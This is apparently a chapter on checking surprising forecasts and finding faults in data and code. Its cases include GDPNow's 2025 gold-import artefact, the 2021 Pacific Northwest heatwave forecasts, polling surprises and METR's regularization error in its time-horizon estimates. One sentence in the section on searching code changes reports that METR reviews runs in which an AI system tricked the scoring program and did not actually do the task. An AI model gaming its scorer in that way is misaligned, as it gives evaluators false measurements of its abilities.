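1. **Which input moved the forecast?** Staff can put back the previous day's inputs one at a time and run the model again. If one of them returns the forecast to its usual level, that is the input to examine.
2. **Does that input measure what the model assumes?** In the invented example, the model assumes that each row is one patient. After site A changed its records system, each patient had two rows.
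3. **Does independent evidence agree?** This comes third because the reviewer must know which input is suspect before choosing evidence that does not depend on it.
4. **Is there a mechanism?** Something must be able to cause a change of that size. The question comes last because people can think of an explanation for almost any number. A good explanation also predicts details that the reviewer can check. In the invented closure, for example, the extra patients should go mainly to the sites nearest the closed hospital, while a cold spell should raise all three sites by the same percentage.

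### Whether to warn before the answer is known

The bed managers may need a number before these questions are answered. Even if a fault is 80% likely, the decision also depends on how much harm would come from using a wrong forecast or rejecting a correct one.

Suppose that missing a real surge costs the invented trust five times as much as a false alarm. If the cost of a false alarm is 1, a warning has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and silence has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1. The trust should warn, even though the forecast is probably wrong. In general, if missing a real event costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, a warning is justified when the probability that the event is real exceeds

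1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 5, this is about 17%, so the invented case is a close call. The two choices would be equally good if *k* were 4.

Warning staff doesn't require publishing 300 as the forecast. The probability-weighted average of the two possibilities, 220, would also be a poor number to publish because hardly anyone expects about 220 patients. A more useful message would be that the pipeline shows 300, that this is probably a fault, and that managers should find out which staff could come in at short notice.

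If there is time for a check, the same arithmetic gives its value. The table shows the expected loss from each option in the invented example, counting one false alarm as a loss of 1.

| Course of action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1.00 |
| Warn | 0.80 |
| Consult a model on the same feed, then decide | 0.76 |
| Consult an independent model, then decide | 0.24 |

The independent model also predicts a surge one time in five. When it does, the trust issues a warning, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. Otherwise, the trust stays silent, with a 5% chance of missing a surge. Consulting the model that uses the same feed takes just as long and saves almost nothing.

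False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. At the invented rates, a forecast like 300 appears about twice a year, so always warning would produce three false alarms every two years. Staff would probably tolerate that, but they would not tolerate one a week. At that rate, the trust would have to count staff's loss of confidence in the warnings as part of the harm from false alarms.

### GDPNow in 2025

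In early 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model produced a surprising estimate that was partly an artefact and partly real. GDPNow produces a nowcast, an estimate of US economic growth in the current quarter made before the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the official figure. The model updates its estimate after each major data release, and nobody adjusts the result by hand.

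GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter growth fell from an annual rate of 2.3% on 26 February to −1.5% on 28 February. The source of the fall was easy to identify because GDPNow divides its total into contributions from different parts of the economy. *A Comment on GDPNow* (Calculated Risk, 2025) quotes the Atlanta Fed's explanation that the contribution of net exports had fallen from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points, which accounts for 3.3 points of the 3.8-point fall. The cause was an advance report on January's trade, which showed a surge in imports.

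The next question was whether those imports were the kind the model assumed. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports, which are already included in the figures for spending and stocks. An imported car, for example, lowers net exports but raises consumer spending or dealers' stocks by the same amount. Much of January's surge was gold, most of it moving from foreign vaults to American ones. Pendered explains in *GDPNow* that the model treated the gold as a good that people would consume. The model subtracted the gold without adding it anywhere else.

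The BEA adjusts for gold when it calculates GDP, but GDPNow did not. Mish's *How Did Gold Imports Exacerbate the Huge Decline in GDPNow Nowcast* reproduces an email in which Patrick Higgins, the model's creator, confirmed this. The model was misspecified because its design treated all imports alike, but there was no fault in the data or the code. The misspecification had done little harm while gold imports were small.

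The gold was hard to see in the advance report, which gives only six broad categories of goods and includes gold bars in "industrial supplies and materials". Even the main table of the full trade report did not list most of the bars as gold, according to the Atlanta Fed, because it classifies them as "finished metal shapes". A separate BEA table, published on 6 March, showed that gold imports had risen from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January. The increase accounted for about 60% of the widening in the goods trade deficit.

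There was earlier evidence in Swiss trade figures, which often come out a week or more before the advance US report. Swiss gold exports to the United States had risen from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025. They rose because owners were moving gold into the United States before possible tariffs, and much of it passed through Switzerland, where refiners recast bars from London into the size that the New York market accepts.

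#### The size of the correction

The Atlanta Fed later worked out how much the gold could matter:

1. Gold imports averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February. If they stayed there in March, they would be $22.2 billion a month above the average for the previous quarter.
2. Multiplying by 12 gives about $266 billion a year, or roughly 0.9% of US GDP.
3. GDP growth is stated at an annual rate, which multiplies a quarter's change by about four. Removing the gold would therefore add about 3.6 percentage points to growth.

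The nowcasts with and without gold differed by only a little more than half of this, so adding 3.6 points to the published figure would have overcorrected. The difference was smaller because the model predicted less gold in March and did not rely entirely on the monthly trade data.

Higgins normally leaves the code alone once a quarter has begun. The one earlier exception, in April 2020, came from the opposite problem. GDPNow had a filter that replaced any value more than ten interquartile ranges from its median, where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model*, the filter flagged some March 2020 figures as outliers, including the jump in unemployment claims. These figures reflected real effects of the pandemic, so the bank removed the filter.

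Starting on 6 March 2025, the bank published a version that left out gold alongside the standard one. The first two gold-adjusted figures below come from a note by Higgins, which Mish reproduces in *Statement from Pat Higgins on Gold Impact to GDPNow Forecast*. The other nowcasts come from the Atlanta Fed (2025).

| Date | Standard nowcast | Gold-adjusted nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 2.3% | – |
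| 28 February | −1.5% | – |
| 3 March | −2.8% | – |
| 6 March | −2.4% | −0.4% |
| 7 March | −1.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 April | −3.7% | −1.4% |
| 16 April | −2.2% | −0.1% |
| 24 April | −2.5% | −0.4% |
| 29 April | −2.7% | −1.5% |

Running both versions let readers see how much of the fall came from gold. By 6 March, the standard nowcast had dropped 4.7 points from its level of 26 February. Gold accounted for about 2 points of that, and the other 2.7 remained after the correction. Some of the remainder had nothing to do with trade, since the second drop, on 3 March, followed a manufacturing survey and construction data.

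The bank also compared both versions with evidence that did not depend on trade data. Growth in manufacturing output and in goods production usually move together, with a correlation of 0.76 since 1972. The standard nowcast implied a combination of the two well outside the range that would normally contain 95% of quarters. The gold-adjusted nowcast was just inside that range, which suggested that even this version might be slightly too pessimistic.

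#### The official figure

On 30 April, the gold-adjusted version became the standard model, and the BEA published its first estimate for the quarter, which showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 0.3%, the first fall in three years. The final standard nowcast was 2.4 points too low and the adjusted one 1.2 points too low. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) puts the average miss of the model's final nowcasts since 2021 at 0.65 points.

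The adjusted nowcast had been almost exactly right five days earlier. Its last update added data showing another surge in imports in March, which this time was not mainly gold. Companies that import goods ahead of tariffs normally store them, so inventories should have risen too. GDPNow estimated that inventories added 0.30 points to growth, while the BEA's figure was 2.25, partly because BEA staff had adjusted the March data to account for the imports. GDPNow's estimate for net exports was about 0.8 points too high, which partly offset the inventory error. Together, the two errors account for nearly all of the 1.2-point miss.

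People who dismissed the negative nowcast did not do well either. On 7 March, Calculated Risk's *Q1 GDP Tracking* (2025) correctly called it "likely way too low" because of the gold, and cited a Bank of America estimate of 1.9%. Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025) reports that the New York Fed's model showed about 2.6% in mid-April. That was 2.9 points too high, a larger miss than the uncorrected GDPNow's on the same day. Finding an artefact in a surprising forecast doesn't justify returning to the previous forecast, because the artefact may explain only part of the change.

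The correction was narrow. In January 2026, new trade data raised the estimated contribution of net exports to growth in the last quarter of 2025 from −0.31 to +1.99 percentage points, and the nowcast rose above 5%. Cetina, in *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, points out that exports of gold and other precious metals, such as silver and platinum, had jumped. A rule that removes only gold would leave the other metals in.

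### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021

GDPNow's first nowcast after the trade report overstated the fall. By contrast, the extreme forecasts for the heatwave in the north-western United States and western Canada in late June 2021 were, if anything, too mild. Lytton, in British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, breaking Canada's record by 4.6 °C. *Predicting the unprecedented* (Emerton, Brimicombe and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of over 1,000 excess deaths.

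Weather centres run each model many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an ensemble. If most runs agree, the forecast is less sensitive to small errors in the observations. Emerton and colleagues examined the forecasts of the European weather centre, ECMWF, for the area around Lytton on 28–30 June. They judged how extreme these forecasts were by comparing them with 1,200 earlier forecasts for the same place and season.

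- **14 June:** some runs began to show temperatures above the highest value in those 1,200 forecasts.
- **18 June:** every run was well above average.
- **21 June:** the centre's single high-resolution forecast was above the previous maximum and stayed there.
- **23 June:** all 50 runs of the ensemble were above it too, five days before the peak.

#### How forecasters treated the numbers

*The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021* (White, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) includes an operational meteorologist's view of how the event was forecast. Forecasters' warnings lagged behind the models. On 18 June, meteorologists said a heatwave was likely. By 21 June, the ensemble clearly indicated extreme heat, and all-time records looked possible. Forecasters are usually reluctant to predict extremes a week ahead for fear of "crying wolf", but the agreement within the ensemble was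 strong enough for them to warn of extreme heat. Between 23 and 25 June, they said all-time records would fall.

Some forecasters were less confident. In its *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2021) for 21 June, the US National Weather Service's Weather Prediction Center noted "considerable spread" between models from the fifth day onward. On the same day, the Seattle meteorologist Cliff Mass expected the city to escape the worst of the heat, with highs in the mid-90s Fahrenheit (about 35 °C). Two days later, in *An Historical Heat Wave with Record-Breaking Temperatures over the Northwest* (2021), he described a European forecast of about 114 °F for Portland, seven degrees above its record, and wrote that it was "hard to believe my eyes". One of his readers asked whether the US model was simply bad, because it showed over 110 °F in Seattle.

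Joe Boomgard-Zagrodnik, an agricultural meteorologist at Washington State University, had a similar first reaction, wondering whether it was "just the models being wonky" (Bush and Bernton, 2021, *'Jaw-dropping' forecast is warning sign of climate change's future impact in Washington*). His suspicion fits Twyman's law and was a reasonable place to start. He then looked at the data himself.

Agreement between models changed forecasters' minds. Masters and Henson, in *The cool, lush Pacific Northwest roasts in Death Valley-like temperatures*, write that the forecasts were easy to dismiss until several runs of several models converged. Agreement among 50 runs of one model is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake in the model's physics would affect all 50. Separate models from Europe, the United States and Canada are a better check, although they start from many of the same observations.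 The Canadian model had predicted that the heat would weaken sooner than the other models did, but by 24 June it agreed with them. The Weather Prediction Center described all-time records as "possible" that day and "probable" the next.

The models also showed a physical mechanism for the heat, an exceptionally strong area of high pressure with sinking air and clear skies a few days after the summer solstice. A weather model calculates temperatures from physical equations, so it can produce a value that has never occurred before, whereas a method that only extrapolates from past temperatures may be unable to. *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting* notes that widely used statistical methods, applied to the records up to 2020, implied that such a heatwave would never happen.

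#### How the forecasts scored

The verification company ForecastWatch compared the automated US model, GFS, with forecasts from 16 providers and the National Weather Service. The GFS forecasts issued each day from a week to two days ahead were all within 1 °F of the actual high. The other forecasts were too low even one day ahead, especially those with more human input. ForecastWatch thinks forecasters saw a risk in predicting unprecedented heat.

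Its summary probably makes the automated model look more accurate than it was. Emerton and colleagues found that ECMWF's forecasts were 2–5 °C too low across large areas even one to three days ahead, and that earlier forecasts put the heat too far south-east. White and colleagues found that forecasts at the start of the heatwave, including the US and Canadian ensembles, were often 1–3 °C too low. An average across several places could still come within 1 °F if forecasts that were too high in some places offset those that were too low in others.

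Figures for individual cities are also less one-sided. The table shows, in degrees Fahrenheit, the European model's forecast highs from 23 June, as Mass described them, the highs the Weather Service forecast shortly before the heatwave, and the observed highs. The Weather Service forecasts are from Bush and Bernton for Portland and The Washington Post's *‘Historic, dangerous, prolonged and unprecedented’ heat wave swells over Pacific Northwest* (2021) for Seattle. The observed highs are from WeatherNation's *A Closer Look at the Pacific Northwest and Western Canada*.

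| City and day | Previous record | European model | Weather Service | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, 27 June | 107 | 110 | 109 | 112 |
| Portland, 28 June | 107 | 114 | 104 | 116 |
| Seattle, 27 June | 103 | 101 | 103 | 104 |
| Seattle, 28 June | 103 | 105 | 106 | 108 |

The Weather Service's forecasts for Seattle were slightly better than the European model's, though they used more recent data. Its one large error was in Portland on the Monday, when its forecast was 12 degrees too low. Mass had warned that Monday was much less certain and might bring slight cooling in the west, so the low forecast may reflect a judgement about timing rather than disbelief in the model.

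Missing a deadly heatwave does far more harm than opening cooling centres unnecessarily, so a warning was justified well before forecasters were sure of the exact temperature. They rightly strengthened the wording of their warnings in stages as the evidence improved. Their temperature forecasts were less successful. A forecaster who lowers an extreme forecast towards the old record "to be safe" is more likely to miss a deadly heatwave.

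### Three surprising results in elections

The heatwave is a famous case because the surprising forecast was right. Elections offer a more balanced set of examples.

On the eve of Britain's May 2015 general election, most final polls had the Conservatives and Labour roughly level. A telephone poll by Survation put the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%. Survation's chief executive, Damian Lyons Lowe, later wrote that the figures looked so out of line with every other poll that he "chickened out" of publishing them. The Conservatives won by more than six points.

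Withholding the poll was understandable. If the parties had really been level, a simple random sample of 1,000 people would have shown a lead of six points or more only about 1% of the time. But the other polls were weaker evidence than the same number of independent polls would have been, because they shared a fault, much like two models on the same data feed. The official inquiry into the 2015 polls, led by Patrick Sturgis, concluded that the main cause of the error was unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives. The inquiry also could not rule out herding, in which pollsters make choices that bring their results closer to everyone else's. When a company withholds an unusual poll, the next one looks even less believable.

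Most forecasters expected the Conservatives to increase their majority in the UK general election of June 2017. On 31 May, YouGov published a model that estimated the vote in every constituency from a large number of interviews and the characteristics of local voters. It predicted about 310 Conservative seats, short of the 326 needed for a majority, and was widely ridiculed. The Conservatives won 317. The model was more accurate than YouGov's own conventional poll, published on the eve of the vote, which showed a Conservative lead of seven points. The actual lead was between two and three.

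In the third case, by contrast, the surprising forecast was wrong. Ann Selzer had run Iowa's best-known poll for decades and had a reputation for publishing unusual results that proved correct. In 2020, her final poll gave Donald Trump a seven-point lead in the state when other polls showed a close race, and he won by eight. Her final poll of the 2024 election, published on 2 November, had Kamala Harris ahead by 47% to 44%, but Trump won Iowa by 13 points.

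Selzer's poll was off by 16 points. It included about 800 likely voters, so the standard error of the lead (the typical error from random sampling) was about 3.4 points. A miss of nearly five standard errors is too large to reasonably attribute to chance. Something must have been wrong with who answered or how the poll counted them, but Selzer's review did not find the cause. Her earlier successes were a reason to take the figure seriously, but they didn't make it independent evidence about 2024. Another poll that weekend showed Trump about ten points ahead.

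It was still right to publish the Iowa poll. People who average polls can allow for an outlier only if it is published. If polling companies withhold just the surprising results, the average will look more certain than it is. One remedy is for companies to decide whether to publish a poll before seeing the numbers, and to withhold it afterwards only if staff find a fault.

### The chance that the model itself is wrong

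A forecast can also be surprising because it gives an event almost no chance. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a low probability can't be taken at face value, because the argument behind it may be flawed. They were writing about risks such as a particle accelerator causing a catastrophe.

Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the model or argument is sound. Then

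P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A model gives only the first probability in this formula. Suppose it is one in a million, that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk is 1% if so. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in 10,000. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A more precise calculation within the same model would hardly help. If it reduced the one in a million to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 10,000.

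Ord and colleagues illustrate the danger with Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did. More care with the rest of the calculation would not have corrected this mistake.

A second, independent argument helps much more. If two models each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. If the risk is still 1% when both are wrong, the second term falls to one in a million. If both models rely on the same doubtful assumption, the term stays close to one in 10,000.

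The argument's weakness is that someone has to supply the two 1% figures. Reviewers can base the chance that a model is wrong on how often similar models have failed. The chance of the event if the model is wrong is harder to estimate, and a careless choice can make any event seem alarming. A flaw in a safety argument for a particle accelerator does not make a catastrophe 1% likely, since other evidence may still rule it out. The formula is more useful for showing which number matters most than for producing a precise answer.

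*The Economist*'s 2020 model gave Joe Biden more than a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the model was badly wrong, and who would have given Biden a 50% chance in that case, should have put his overall chance at about 97%. Such figures are easier to estimate for routine forecasts, which have a record of past failures.

Estimates of how rare the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave was depended far more on the choice of model than on any calculation within one. According to the University of Washington's *A New Paper Synthesizing Studies on the June 2021 Pacific Northwest Heat*, studies that used climate simulations put the event anywhere between once in 56 years and once in 100,000 years.

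If the forecast errors in the invented hospital example follow a bell curve, the chance that admissions exceed the forecast by more than 50 (five standard deviations) on a given day is about one in 3.5 million. But faults occur on 2% of days, and if one in five faults makes the forecast too low by that much, an error this large will happen about one day in 250. Managers who plan for such days should use the one-in-250 figure.

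## Tracing a fault through the data and the code

A reviewer who decides that a forecast is probably the result of a fault still has to find the fault. Editing the code until the number looks normal can leave the original fault in place and add a second one. The steps below usually save time when the fault is hard to find, though they may take longer when it is easy.

1. Save everything that produced the forecast: the inputs, reference tables, settings, code version and random seed. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of "random" numbers.)
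2. Run the saved version again and check that it gives the same odd forecast. If it doesn't, the forecast depended on something that nobody saved, such as an answer from an outside service.
3. Compare the output of each stage with the last good run, and find the earliest stage that differs.
4. If many changes could be responsible, test the halfway point and discard the half that cannot contain the fault.
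5. Cut down the input to the smallest example that still fails.
6. Check that the suspected fault accounts for the whole discrepancy.
7. Repair it and rerun past forecasts, using the inputs saved on each date so that later information doesn't leak into them.
8. Turn the smallest failing example into a permanent test.

### A second record for the largest site

Suppose the invented hospital pipeline keeps a reference table with one record for each site, giving its code, name and region. Post-processing uses the code to match each site's forecast to its record, then adds up the matched forecasts. Site A, the largest, changes its name, and a clerk adds a record with the new name without deleting the old one. Site A's forecast now matches two records, so post-processing counts it twice. That night the pipeline forecasts 300 admissions instead of 200.

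The input checks all pass because the admissions data are correct. The check that the parts sum to the total also passes if it runs after the lookup, since 100 + 100 + 60 + 40 is 300. A comparison with last week's value flags the forecast, and staff open the log, the file where each stage records what it did. The table shows the invented entries.

| Stage | Last good run | Odd run |
|---|---|---|
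| Collection | 1,400 rows | 1,400 rows |
| Cleaning | 21 counts, site averages 100, 60, 40 | 21 counts, site averages 100, 60, 40 |
| Model | 3 forecasts, sum 200 | 3 forecasts, sum 200 |
| Lookup in the reference table | 3 rows, sum 200 | 4 rows, sum 300 |
| Release | 200 | 300 |

The lookup introduced the fault. On real days the admissions would differ a little between the two runs, so the sums would not match exactly, but the lookup should always return three rows for three forecasts. A log that recorded only the final total would not have helped locate the fault.

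Staff then need to know whether a change in the code or in the table caused the fault. In the invented case, yesterday's table gives 200 with either yesterday's code or today's, and today's table gives 300 with either, so staff don't need to search the code changes. To find the smallest failing example, they remove sites B and C and replace site A's forecast with 1. The lookup returns two rows that sum to 2, so one forecast and two records are enough to reproduce the fault.

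The size of the error also matches, because the total in the invented example is too high by exactly site A's forecast. If the total had been 318, the second record would have left 18 admissions unexplained, and staff would have had to keep looking. People can easily stop too early at this point. Anyone who blamed gold for all of GDPNow's fall in 2025 would have made that mistake, because gold explained only part of it.

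In this invented example, staff delete the old record and rerun the past month's forecasts. Only forecasts made since the clerk's edit should change. If an earlier one also changes, either the fault is older than they thought or the repair has changed something else. Staff then add a test that each site code occurs only once in the reference table, and another that the lookup returns as many rows as it receives. The second test would also catch a site missing from the table.

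A programmer in a hurry might instead cap the total at 250, a little above the busiest day on record. In the invented case, the pipeline would then publish 250, which is still 50 too high but no longer looks absurd. If the extra record had been for site C, the total would have been 240, and the cap would have had no effect. In a real surge to 300 patients, it would leave 50 of them out of the forecast. A cap is a reasonable temporary measure if the pipeline sends an alert whenever the cap applies and logs the uncapped number.

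#### Separating two changes

Swapping one component at a time is less conclusive when the results are noisy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had this problem in January 2026. It estimates each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the system completes half the time. METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software, and many estimates had changed. To find out how much the software contributed, it ran some systems on the same tasks in both the old and new software. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3, in minutes.

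| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new software appears to lower o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raise it by 3 minutes on the new ones. These differences are weak evidence, because the interval around each time horizon estimate runs from about half its value to nearly double. METR also compared the scores task by task, which removes the variation between tasks. On the old tasks, o3 and one other system out of five did significantly better with the old software. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

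### Searching a thousand code changes

If the fault is in the code, staff can search the code's history for the change that caused it. Suppose programmers have made 1,000 changes since the last version known to be good. Staff run the version halfway through on the saved inputs. If its output is correct, the fault came later, and if not, it came earlier. Each test roughly halves the number of changes left to search, so ten tests are enough to find the faulty one.

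Finding the faulty change among *n* changes takes at most *k* tests, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which 2^*k* is at least *n*. Ten tests are enough for 1,024 changes, and 20 for about a million. Git, the most widely used program for tracking versions of code, automates the search with its "bisect" command.

Bisection assumes that the fault stays in every version after the change that introduced it, and that every test result is correct. The second assumption often fails for models that use random numbers. If each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the results in a ten-test search are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Running each test three times with different seeds and taking the majority result raises this to 93%, but requires 30 runs instead of ten.

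Two faults can also overlap. If two separate changes each added 50 patients to an invented forecast of 200, a search for the first version that exceeds 210 would find only the earlier one. Repairing that one would still leave a total of 250, which is why step 6 matters. The change a search finds may also not be the mistake. If a programmer had started using the invented reference table a month after the clerk spoiled it, the search would find the programmer's change, although the fault was in the table.

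Staff can also halve the data repeatedly, which can find a single bad row among 1,400 in eleven tests. But some faults appear only when two rows are present together, such as two copies of the same patient's record. If the copies fall into different halves, neither half produces the error. Staff then have to remove smaller blocks of rows, putting a block back if the error disappears without it.

Language models can help people read large amounts of material. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff look for runs in which an AI system tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and staff all flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before finalising any change to a score. A programmer can likewise treat a language model's diagnosis of a bug as a lead to check, and can accept the suggested repair,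 regardless of its source, if it makes the smallest failing example pass and accounts for the whole discrepancy.

### Testing code when nobody knows the right answer

In the invented hospital example, staff knew that site A had about 100 admissions. They often don't know the approximate value of something a model estimates from data, such as the effect of cold weather on admissions. They can still test the code in several ways.

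#### Simulated data

A programmer can test code by making up data with a known answer and checking that the code recovers it. For the invented trust, the programmer could simulate 1,000 days on which every degree below zero adds exactly 5% to admissions, then run the program that estimates the effect.

One estimate can miss by chance, so the programmer repeats the simulation. Suppose 200 runs give an average of 4.6%, and single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The standard error of the average is 0.7/√200, or about 0.05 percentage points, so the average is about eight standard errors below the true value. Either the code has a bug, or the method is biased for this kind of data.

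Some models produce a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single estimate. Simulation-based calibration tests whether those distributions are right:

1. Draw a true value at random from the distribution that the model assumes before it has seen any data.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Fit the model and take 99 independent draws from the distribution it produces.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true value.
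5. Repeat the whole procedure, for example 1,000 times.

If the code is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so each should occur about ten times. Too many counts near both 0 and 99 mean the distributions are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. If low counts dominate, the draws are usually above the true value, so the estimates are too high.

Neither method can detect a misspecification. The invented rule of 5% per degree would pass, because the simulated patients would obey it.

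#### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. The tester doesn't need to know what either output should be. On a day without closures, the invented hospital pipeline should meet all of these conditions:

- Changing the order of the rows leaves the forecast unchanged.
- Doubling every count doubles the forecast.
- Adding a site with no admissions leaves the total unchanged.
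- Swapping the labels of two sites leaves the total unchanged.

The last test would have exposed the second record for site A. Suppose the tester swaps the labels A and C in the invented admissions data but leaves the reference table alone. Code A now has 40 admissions and code C has 100. The lookup still counts code A twice, so the total falls from 300 to 40 + 40 + 60 + 100 = 240. The total should not depend on the labels, so the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing that the right answer is 200.

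The test would pass if the tester also swapped the labels in the invented reference table, because the site with 100 admissions would again have two records and the total would stay at 300.

#### Independent programs

Another approach is to have two teams write the same calculation separately and compare the results. This is expensive, but competing companies have sometimes already written the programs. Firms that process seismic data, which oil and gas companies use to look for deposits, kept their software secret from one another but used many of the same published algorithms. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, used this to compare commercial packages over four years.

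*How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) reproduces the original summary, which mentions 15 or so packages. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) gives more detail and describes nine, each typically about 750,000 lines long. All nine processed the same data with 14 published algorithms in a fixed order, and the researchers compared the results after each algorithm. A 46-page document specified the order and the exact value of every setting. The researchers also wrote two independent versions of their comparison software.

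After reading in the data and converting its format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, apart from subtle errors in two of them, which the developers confirmed. During later processing, agreement fell from six significant figures to one. Some results were also shifted by one or two time steps, a typical sign of a program that starts counting at the wrong position in a list. Hatton corrected for these shifts before measuring the disagreement, so they did not inflate it.

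Hatton and Roberts found that the average difference grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. Each algorithm took about 5,000 lines, so 14 of them would produce a difference of around 17%, which is consistent with results that agree to one significant figure. Hatton considered and rejected other causes, and attributed the difference to software faults. All the companies had quality systems and written testing policies, so they were not unusually careless.

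The growth rate is no guide to modern code, because these packages date from the early 1990s. A forecasting team can learn more from the researchers' decision to compare intermediate results as well as final ones. The final results alone would have shown that the packages disagreed, but not where the disagreement began.

When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong or they are doing different things. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, because two programmers can misread a specification in the same way. Hatton and Roberts report that the disagreement in their study was not random, so averaging the packages' results would not reliably cancel the errors. If one language model writes both programs, or writes a program and its tests from the same instructions, a misreading could affect both.

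Static analysis software can find some faults in code without running it. Hatton used it on more than five million lines of scientific and commercial code already in regular use. On average, one in seven calls between parts of a Fortran program had an inconsistency, such as the wrong type of input, compared with one in 37 in C. He estimated that static analysis could detect the causes of perhaps 40% of software failures. It can miss a penalty term that nobody intended, however, because such a term can be valid code.

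### METR's regularization mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake of this kind in the program that calculates its time horizons. On 20 March it published *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note in which the statistician Alexander Barry explains the mistake and compares it with other uncertainties.

METR knows roughly how long a human expert needs for each task, and it has each AI system attempt the task several times. It then fits a curve that gives the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a human a time *t*:

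*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation is easier to use in terms of odds: *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

For each system, the program was meant to find the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. This means maximising the weighted log-likelihood

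*L* = Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

where the sum runs over all tasks, and *S* is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate. Instead of *L*, the program maximised

*C* × *L* − *β*²

with *C* set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization. They use it to stop a model from fitting extreme values to a small amount of data, and some common software for this type of curve includes it by default.

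#### Why the penalty flattened the curves

Lowering *β* slightly from the value that maximises *L* barely changes the likelihood, because any smooth function is level at its peak, but it does reduce *β*². The program therefore always returned a slope somewhat below the best-fitting one. It stopped where the loss in fit balanced the gain from the smaller penalty, where *C* times the rate of change of *L* equals 2*β*.

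The effect on the time horizon depended on how capable the system was. The penalty did not involve *h*, so the program could still adjust *h* freely, and at the best *h* the weighted number of predicted successes equals the observed number:

Σ *w*(*S* − *p*) = 0

A flatter curve therefore had to pivot around the bulk of the data. A strong system completes most of METR's tasks, so the pivot is at a high success rate, among tasks shorter than the system's time horizon. Beyond the pivot, a flatter curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

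In an invented example, a strong system succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, and its curve passes through that point whatever its slope, *β*. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, so the time horizon, *h*, is 3 × 4^(1/*β*) hours. This is 12 hours with a slope of 1 and 14 hours with a slope of 0.9, so correcting the slope from 0.9 to 1 would cut the time horizon by 14%. For an invented weak system that succeeds on 20% of 12-minute tasks, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.9 reduces the time horizon from 3 minutes to about 2.6.

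METR reports the same pattern in the real results, where the penalty tended to raise the 50% time horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, with less effect on systems in between. METR corrected this by raising *C* to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible and was easier than removing it from the code. The correction reduced recent systems' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

The penalty had little effect while there was plenty of data, but it mattered more as systems improved because METR was running out of difficult tasks. It has none longer than 30 hours. When a system fails only a few of the longest tasks, there is little evidence about how steeply its success rate falls, so even a small penalty can change the estimated slope. Beth Barnes of METR gives the same explanation in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*.

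#### How the mistake could have come to light

METR's update log gives the date of the correction, and Barry's note gives the formula, but neither describes how METR found the mistake. METR had published its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 11 days before the correction. That system was closest to the limit of the tasks, so its result may have prompted a closer look, but the dates alone don't establish this.

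Barnes concludes that analysts should always plot their data. A plot helps, but a slightly shallow curve is hard to notice, especially since the correct curve doesn't fit the shortest tasks well either. Simulated data would have been a more sensitive test. A programmer could have simulated a system with a known time horizon of 12 hours and checked whether the program's estimates averaged well above that.

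A metamorphic test would have been even simpler. Entering every result twice multiplies *L* by a constant, which leaves the best-fitting *h* and *β* unchanged. With the penalty, however, the extra data reduce the relative weight of *β*², so the estimates change. The program would have failed this test with any AI system's results.

### Where a mistake becomes a disputable choice

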